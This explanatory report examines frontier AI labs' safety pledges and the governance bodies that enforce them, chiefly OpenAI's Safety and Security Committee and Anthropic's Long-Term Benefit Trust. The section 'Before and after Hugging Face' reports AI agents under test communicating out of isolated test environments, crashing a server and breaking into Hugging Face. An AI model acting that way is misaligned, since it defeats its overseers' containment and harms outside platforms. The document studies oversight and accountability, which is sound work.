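# How AI Labs Carry Out Their Pledges of Caution, Public Consultation and Cooperation

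## What the labs promised, and how to tell whether a promise is kept

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Several of these companies say the technology could do enormous harm, and since 2018 they have published pledges to hold back when a model looks too dangerous, consult the public on major decisions, let outsiders check their work, and cooperate rather than race. A pledge here means a public statement that a company will or will not do something, whether or not anyone can enforce it.

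Often nobody can tell whether a lab has kept a promise. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Labs carry out their pledges mostly through internal means (boards of directors, trusts, committees and written safety policies). Some outside testers, a few public consultations, agreements between competitors and some laws also play a part.

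### The founding texts

The OpenAI Charter is the oldest. OpenAI published it in 2018, and Dario Amodei, then a research executive there and now the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote most of it, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commitments come under four headings:

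- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI undertakes to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own.
- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI promises safety research. It also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it (the stop-and-assist clause).
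- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI argues that it has to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough.
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI will work with other research and policy institutions, though it expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it publishes.

"Long-term safety" and "Technical leadership" are in tension, because a company that believes it must lead in order to matter always has a reason not to step aside.

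OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* followed in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. It is an essay rather than a list of commitments, but it is the source of the often-repeated wording on audits and consultation. OpenAI thought it "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and said it would give more detail later that year. It also called for close public scrutiny of every AGI project and "public consultation for major decisions". OpenAI said that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

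Anthropic, whose seven founders all came from OpenAI, put its basic promise in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The wording has changed slightly since the 2021 certificate, which referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found updated language in copies of every later certificate up to 2024.

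Governments brokered the other two texts. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI posted them in full. Among other things, the companies promised to carry out internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave or to find out what harm it could help with), publish a report for each significant new release, protect unreleased models from theft, and share safety information through a forum. They meant the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

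On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, a co-host, highlighted that the signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a written policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Each company also agreed to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories also committed, "in the extreme," not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below those thresholds.

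### The Charter in 2026

OpenAI has published new commitments alongside its Charter without amending it. On April 26, 2026, its chief executive, Altman (2026), listed five principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* again committed the company to empowering people broadly rather than concentrating power. The Charter stayed on the company's website, and in September *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, could still check OpenAI's newest model against the Charter's definition of AGI.

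In April, Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) found no mention of stepping aside for another project in OpenAI's updated principles. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but this is a forecast that doesn't specify what would trigger such a period or what OpenAI would do. Business Insider, in a comparison available as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, saw a broader shift from commitments by OpenAI to suggestions for everyone else.

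Labs do still make some explicit promises. Altman promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", which outsiders can check. The first case is already a problem, because he does not mention the Charter, and a reader cannot tell whether its stop-and-assist clause still guides the company or has lapsed without an announcement. OpenAI could answer that nothing has changed, since the Charter is still there, but it would help if the company said so.

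### Four kinds of pledge

In these texts, the labs promise caution, public input, outside review and cooperation. Each kind of promise has vague and precise versions, and the precise ones tend to be narrower than a casual reader would expect.

**Caution.** In 2023 OpenAI described itself as "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models". Even a hasty release wouldn't clearly contradict this, because OpenAI didn't say how cautious it would be or what would fall short. The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk rules out a specific act, but it is weak because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and makes its own assessment. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change in public. The Seoul promise that is easiest to check is to publish a framework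 by the summit in France, because a company either published one by then or didn't.

The founding texts are weakest on public input. OpenAI wrote that there should be "public consultation for major decisions", but did not say who must do the consulting, which decisions are major or what weight the answers would carry. Altman's 2026 version, that "key decisions about AI" should go through democratic processes, has the same gaps. The Seoul text comes closest to a precise promise. In it, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and checking the company's adherence to its framework. This is a useful promise to disclose, but it does not commit companies to consult, and a company could keep it by explaining that the public takes no part. OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that it planned "experiments for external input"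 on how people may use AI. That promise is modest and checkable, but it concerns the product's behaviour rather than the company's decisions.

**Outside review.** OpenAI's remark about independent audits is an opinion about what is important. The White House commitments are firmer, and include internal and external red-teaming for every major public release within scope and a published report containing the safety evaluations. Anyone can check whether a release has such a report.

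The July 2023 commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, they required nothing of a company for a new model slightly less powerful than a rival's best. The text for later signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one, which closes that gap for companies that trail the leader. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, also found that the companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether senior staff had to see the results first. A company could commission a test, get damning results, publish a summary and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

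**Cooperation.** The Charter's pledge to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions" is so broad that one joint workshop would fulfil it. The White House signatories promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards, and anyone can observe whether they did. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the purpose. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders, as Ee and O'Brien noted at the time. Joining a forum is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, which the stop-and-assist clause would require.

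### Five questions to ask of a pledge

A promise needs to be precise, but a company can make a clear promise and leave nobody in a position to carry it out. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong.

1. *Is the promise specific enough to break?* If no conduct would count as a breach, there is nothing further to check, and praise for keeping the promise means as little as blame for breaking it.
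2. *Who has the power to carry it out?* Somebody has to be able to stop a training run or hold back a release over the objections of people who want it to go ahead. That may be a chief executive, a board, a committee or a regulator. The power to advise is a different thing from the power to halt.
3. *What does the company tell them?* Directors who hear of a dangerous test result after the launch cannot use their powers on it. Much depends on whether they get the raw findings or management's summary, and on whether they can ask for more.
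4. *Is there a visible decision?* A body that has never publicly said no may be approving sound proposals, or settling objections before they come to a vote, or doing nothing. From outside these look the same.
5. *What follows a breach?* The answer might be a lawsuit, the removal of a director, a fine, bad press or nothing.

The fifth question already had a test case by the time of the Seoul summit. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The following month, for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry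 replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". If Politico was right, the three developers faced only press coverage for missing the earlier promise, and were then invited to make another.

Many pledges are conditional, and a conditional pledge whose condition has never arisen is neither kept nor broken. A company that has never judged a model to be above its own intolerable threshold has not shown whether it would stop.

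### Boards, public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

The second question, about power, is partly one of company law. A board of directors oversees a corporation and chooses its chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. In an ordinary company the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in stock. Anthropic says that all the key mechanisms of accountability in this arrangement push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. If a safety pledge would cost money, the stockholders who would lose that money have power over the board.

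A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, created the form in 2013. Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the stated purpose, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, OpenAI's commercial company.

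The public benefit corporation (PBC) form allows directors to put the public ahead of profit, but does much less to make them do so. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that a PBC must report on its progress at least every two years, but the law requires no independent audit. Shareholders can sue over neglect of the company's public purpose if they hold 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth of it, but members of the public have no such right. Anthropic acknowledges this and gives it as the reason for adding the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake who elect some of its directors.

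In its October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that the board may not settle conflicts in their favour. It also has a warning for people counting on its mission, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026): "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

A nonprofit parent goes a step further, because a nonprofit has no shareholders and its directors can in principle serve its purpose alone. Altman gave this reason for OpenAI's form in 2017, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". The parent controls a commercial company, whose investors can own a share of the profits without choosing the board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can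 replace them at any time.

All of this depends on what the purpose is. Alnoor Ebrahim, in Fortune (2026), objects that neither the Foundation's mission nor the Group's explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold either board accountable for it. (In its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI did say that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology".) OpenAI Group's certificate partly answers this objection by requiring directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, when they decide safety and security questions. That is stronger than the usual balancing duty of a PBC, but the directors must still judge what the mission demands.

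### Why the promises are costly to keep

In its Charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A company that holds back a model loses sales, and perhaps staff, to rivals that don't, and the public may be no safer if those rivals release something equally dangerous. So companies prefer to promise restraint on condition that others join in. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

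Anthropic has argued that public benefit and commercial success go together in most day-to-day decisions, because safety research requires frontier models and frontier models require revenue. I find no reason to doubt this for ordinary decisions.

 The pledges matter most in the extreme cases, where a model is both dangerous and valuable, and there the two interests come apart.

Money already committed makes those cases harder. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of them noncancelable. That averages at least $45 billion a year, against revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would still owe the same amount. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*,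 David Hsu of the Wharton School says the company wants investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety may not keep up with what the models can do.

Investors and employees can also pressure a board that they have no legal power to elect. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit acted within their formal powers when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had lost their confidence. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned against the decision, and he returned as chief executive five days later. TIME reported that on the weekend of the dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not.

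## OpenAI: the nonprofit board and its safety committee

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the legal power to hire, evaluate and fire the chief executive, but Altman returned within days. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes his return to an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

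No court overturned Altman's dismissal. The directors could dismiss him, but they couldn't make the staff stay or the investors keep paying. Once both groups sided with him, the board could either give way or insist on its decision and risk losing the company's staff and funding.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had caused the dismissal. The breakdown still mattered for safety oversight, because directors cannot supervise safety if they doubt what their chief executive tells them. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified by video in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over OpenAI's mission that Elon Musk brought to trial in 2026. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," she said of the board, as Courthouse News reported, and she expected the stakes to get much higher.

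### What the Foundation controls

OpenAI's first plan for a new corporate structure would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware and a public campaign pressed for changes, and in October 2025 both states agreed not to oppose a revised plan if OpenAI accepted their conditions. The fullest text of these agreements is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms.

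The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group but held only about 26 per cent of its shares, worth roughly $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, says the stake may since have fallen to about 22 per cent. For that figure, the coalition assumes that OpenAI issued new shares for the full $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

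The size of the stake affects how much money the Foundation has for grants, but not who runs the company. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, with the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove directors, but the California text doesn't call that power "sole", and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain described it as non-exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director too, but only the Foundation could appoint the successor.

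OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells material assets or (with some exceptions) creates new shares that vote on directors. California must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its right to appoint directors. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing wouldn't end the Foundation's control unless the Foundation's board consented.

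The agreements also require OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, which the California text describes as the principles that the company will use to carry out its mission. This makes it harder to argue that the stop-and-assist clause has lapsed. But a duty to publish the clause is much weaker than a duty to prepare to follow it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to describe what steps it has taken.

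The agreements also require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. If a worrying test result suggested holding a model back for two months, the directors could not weigh the lost sales. They could still conclude that a prompt release serves humanity, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

### From advisory panel to veto

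The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began with much less power than it has now. OpenAI (2024) formed it on May 28, 2024, to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its first four members, so he helped review decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. He was still a member when OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, director of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, to the board and the committee. Kolter later became chair. On September 15, 2024, the nonprofit's board gave the committee authority to oversee and review safety and security practices in developing and deploying models.

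The restructuring agreements protect that authority and add to it:

- The SSC stays a committee of the Foundation. OpenAI cannot move it into the commercial company, and must warn California before making any material change to its powers.
- A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is to give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting a release. It can do this even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
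- The SSC's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but may attend all meetings of its board and committees.

The most important of these powers is the power to halt a release even when the model is within the thresholds. A safety framework can only cover dangers that its writers thought of, and OpenAI's staff both write the thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them. The committee can halt a release because it finds a rule inadequate, even if nobody broke it.

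### One release, from test results to the committee

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model and wants to sell it. The decision goes through four stages.

1. Staff test the model. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the Musk trial, report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Kolter described a safety systems team that handles evaluations and guardrails, and a preparedness team that deals with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the company published in October 2026, OpenAI has since dissolved the preparedness team.
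2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, assesses the model's risks. It judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework demands stronger safeguards, and whether the planned safeguards are sufficient.
3. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The SSC reviews the case. It can let the release go ahead, ask for more data, demand further safeguards or stop the release.

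According to a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on releases such as that of Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model in September 2026. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays the report in Ukrainian. The committee's assessment of Astra is not public. The Preparedness Framework does not mention the power to override the thresholds, because as of early September OpenAI had not updated the document since April 2025, six months before the agreements.

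The committee is at a disadvantage because it sees a case only after the chief executive has decided in favour, and the evidence comes from people who work for him. To address this, the agreements entitle the committee's chair to everything that OpenAI Group regularly gives its directors, along with anything else on safety that it shares with them. But if management keeps a bad result from the company's board, this clause gives the chair no right to see it, and McCauley complained that the board itself could not be sure of being informed. The committee can ask for more information, and evidently does.

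### Two formal delays

Outsiders had little evidence of whether the SSC had ever used its powers until May 2026, when Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for information or data before its final review. He added that nobody at the company had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

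This testimony is real evidence, given in court by the person best placed to know. The informal delays may be the more telling part, because they mean releases waited for the committee's questions. They also suggest one reason the arrangement could work better than the old board's. The old board's best-known power was dismissal, and using it in 2023 turned the company against the directors. Directors can ask to wait for more data more often, because such a request threatens nobody's job.

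But the testimony, which became public only because Musk sued, leaves out almost everything needed to judge how strict the committee is. OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long, what worried the committee or what changed before release. Kolter's words could describe a two-week delay to a minor product or a three-month delay to a flagship. He spoke of requests, so the committee may never have had to give an order. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for much.

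The extent of the committee's authority is also unclear. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter took a broad view of the committee's subject, saying "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here" and including security problems and chatbots' effects on people's mental health. The legal definition may be narrower or broader, because the agreements don't define "safety and security", and OpenAI has published neither the contract that is supposed to contain the approval right nor the 2024 resolution on the committee's powers. Nobody outside OpenAI can say, for example, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, a question that Not For Private Gain raises.

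### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation's board considered replacing the company's directors, most of its members would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

In October 2025, Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported critics' doubts about how far the two boards would overlap and who would sit on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with the possible 2027 listing.

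There is a case for having directors sit on both boards. They hear what the company's management tells its board, and on safety questions the law directs them towards the mission on either board. They must also take annual training on their duties to each, though the company's own chief compliance officer helps to give it. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have, but she worries about the people who have to apply it. With so many directors on the commercial board, she told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

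Some directors also have business of their own with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to the company or its market, out of the ten who then sat on the Foundation's board:

| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
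| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with that company, about two months after the agreement with California. D'Angelo was also a founding member of the SSC.

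The agreements require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board meets this requirement if independence means only not being an employee. The wider test is whether a director has any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI Group's board decides whether its own members pass that test, and OpenAI hasn't published the standard it uses. Directors' business ties to OpenAI are a reason to want more than two directors who serve only the Foundation, although a director whose company buys from OpenAI won't necessarily favour a hasty release and might even want the safer product.

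### Paul Christiano

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain complained in its September report that OpenAI hadn't named one. That complaint is out of date, because OpenAI named Paul Christiano on September 9.

Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that made chatbots practical. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he votes as a director of the Foundation, sits on the SSC, and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government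 body that evaluates frontier models. In that role, according to the announcement, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government gives up some of his expertise while he holds both positions.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it responded well. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

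The *OpenAI Report Card* credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum but suggests the appointment was a public relations move, since it came amid an uproar over the company's safety. The timing does look convenient, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have found a critic who knew less about how its models work. As one of a handful of members, he will also have much more weight on the SSC than on the full board, where he has one vote in eleven. His access to the company's board is less secure than Kolter's, because the agreements guarantee observation rights only to the SSC's chair.

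Christiano asks the world to judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders can verify almost nothing that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does.

### Part-time overseers

The SSC's members are part-time directors who have to check the work of a company with about 200 safety staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and as of September it had no chief executive.

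Those hires were for grantmaking. The OpenAI Foundation put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of a programme on AI resilience that will, among other things, support independent testing of models and research into safety problems. That may do a lot of good, but it isn't supervision of OpenAI Group. Taylor made the same distinction at the Musk trial, calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and describing the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was an odd claim from the chair of both boards, because the agreements give the nonprofit the final check on safety. A charitable reading is that he meant the daily work of testing and research, which the company does carry out.

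OpenAI could reply that the committee doesn't need its own staff. The agreements oblige OpenAI Group to lend the Foundation whatever people, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. These terms are generous, but an engineer on loan will return to a manager at OpenAI Group and may not want to be the one who finds a reason to delay a launch. Two or three analysts who worked only for the SSC would cost a trivial share of the Foundation's money.

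### Before and after Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There had been warnings since May, when employees first noticed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were communicating from test environments that should have kept them apart. On July 4 agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7 the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

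Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about any of this before the break-in. The committee either had no chance to use its powers because nobody told it, or was told and then let the tests go on or failed to stop them.

The incident also shows that the SSC's powers are unclear. The agreements mention halting the *release* of a model, but the damage came from testing unreleased models inside the company. The SSC's general authority covers the development of models, and it may require safeguards of any kind, so a broad reading would let it stop a dangerous test. Whether the SSC had to approve the decision to resume on July 7 depends on the wording of the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy, but the public hasn't seen it.

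After the break-in, OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation. This is a proper job for the committee, but an awkward one, because a full investigation would have to cover what the committee itself knew. Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents by the time of Christiano's appointment. According to the TechCrunch report that Сизов relays, OpenAI did not answer a question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the incidents.

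### The coalition's verdict and OpenAI's answers

The September report from Not For Private Gain is a hostile audit, but it is fairly mild on whether OpenAI has kept to the letter of the agreements. Of twenty commitments, it rates OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, where nothing public suggests a breach. It finds partial compliance on one, the protection of teenagers and others, and uncertain compliance on another. The deadlines for two had not yet arrived.

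The coalition rates the remaining three commitments as potentially noncompliant: to consider only the mission in safety decisions, to give the Foundation enough resources, and to keep the company's directors independent. On the first, it argues that because staff saw the warning signs and carried on testing, something other than the mission may have influenced them. The suspicion is fair, but the Hugging Face break-in could equally have come from poor judgement by people who cared only about safety. Minutes of the relevant meetings might settle the question. The complaint about resources is stronger, because OpenAI could answer it with a few numbers and hasn't.

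OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the September report, but it did answer an earlier petition against the restructuring. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The letter predates the agreements, so it is not evidence of how well OpenAI has kept them.

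Christiano's appointment is a better answer, at least to the complaint about a second director. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in its announcement that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and acknowledged that the attorneys general had helped strengthen the framework. It did not mention staff for the committee.

### The annual report

At least once a year, OpenAI Group must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the same time in 2026. None had appeared when the coalition checked in early September, and none seems to have appeared by early December. If OpenAI has published nothing, it is late on the most natural reading of the agreement, though a lawyer might argue that "at least annually" sets no date for the first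 report.

The coalition has asked for the report to cover eight things, including what "safety and security" means, each occasion on which the SSC required safeguards or delayed a model, what the company told the committee about security incidents and when, the committee's funding and staff, and whether the Foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing. OpenAI could supply most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker. It doesn't have to, because the agreement requires the company to demonstrate progress but lets it choose what to include. A report about medical breakthroughs and charitable grants might satisfy the agreement without mentioning the SSC.

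The agreements also do not create any outside panel that could fill the gap. They do not provide for a "Mission Advisory Council", and a body of that name would have no power under them over directors or releases. The nearest equivalent in the California text is the Mission & Strategy Committee, a committee of the Foundation's own board whose members must be available to meet privately with the attorney general twice a year. In April 2025 OpenAI also convened a Nonprofit Commission of outsiders to advise it on how to direct its philanthropy, and it published their report. The commission had no say over models.

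## Anthropic: the trust that elects directors

The main power of Anthropic's trustees is to elect and remove the company's directors, and they have to get most other things they want through those directors. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they can't halt a model's release. But none of the current trustees sits on the board they oversee, so they avoid one of OpenAI's problems.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 so that stockholders would no longer elect every director. When it closed a funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The trust now has a single Class T share, which carries votes for directors but no economic rights, and the trustees can't sell it.

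The trust gained its power in stages. In late 2023 it elected one of five directors and expected to elect three eventually, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The board has since grown to seven seats.

### What the trustees can do

Suppose the trustees think that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. They can warn the board and the executives, because Anthropic describes advising both as part of the trust's job. If the executives disagree, the trustees can urge the directors they elected to force a delay. Those directors may refuse, since they have their own legal duties and don't take orders from the trust. The trustees can then replace them and hope that a new majority will act, but the model may have been on sale for weeks by then.

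The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, but a board can, and directors whom the trust elects could vote to do so. NDTV Profit read the prospectus and found no direct power for the trust to dismiss him. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson likewise told TheWrap that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)".

TheWrap also asked Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there. She thought it could, though Anthropic's general counsel had been telling investors and clients that it could not. Hadfield's view now looks more plausible than the counsel's, because the trust has gone from electing one director to being entitled to elect most of the board.

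The trustees also have some smaller powers. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the certificate of incorporation in force shortly before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. With notice, the trustees could try to use their directors to stop a transfer. The post's examples don't include ordinary product launches. The trust can also request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, according to thesythesis.ai's blog post *The Filing*.

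### Who chooses the trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors and executives have no vote. In principle this protects the trust well, because a trustee who annoys investors or executives needs only the other trustees' support to stay on.

How the process works in practice is less clear, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops wrote in October 2026. The agreement may contain other rules about selection. Loops also found references to a separate, unpublished voting agreement, which might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

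The trust has seats for five people. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, named four trustees as of October 21:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard, who had just joined

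The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had joined the trust only in January. The trust's independence depends on its members having no financial interest in Anthropic, and trustees who might like a senior job there have such an interest, even if the company has good reasons to hire them. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would deal with this. If the trust agreement contains such a rule, it evidently did not apply to Cuéllar.

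Mowshowitz calls the LTBT "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports that description. None of the four current trustees comes from AI safety research, whereas in 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. One defence of the change is that the trustees' main task is to pick good directors, which requires judgement and a wide range of contacts more than technical skill. That defence is weaker for their advisory role, because trustees who can't assess a test result themselves depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret it.

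### Seven seats before the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Until then, according to loops, three groups elected the board's seven directors. Holders of common stock elected two, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four.

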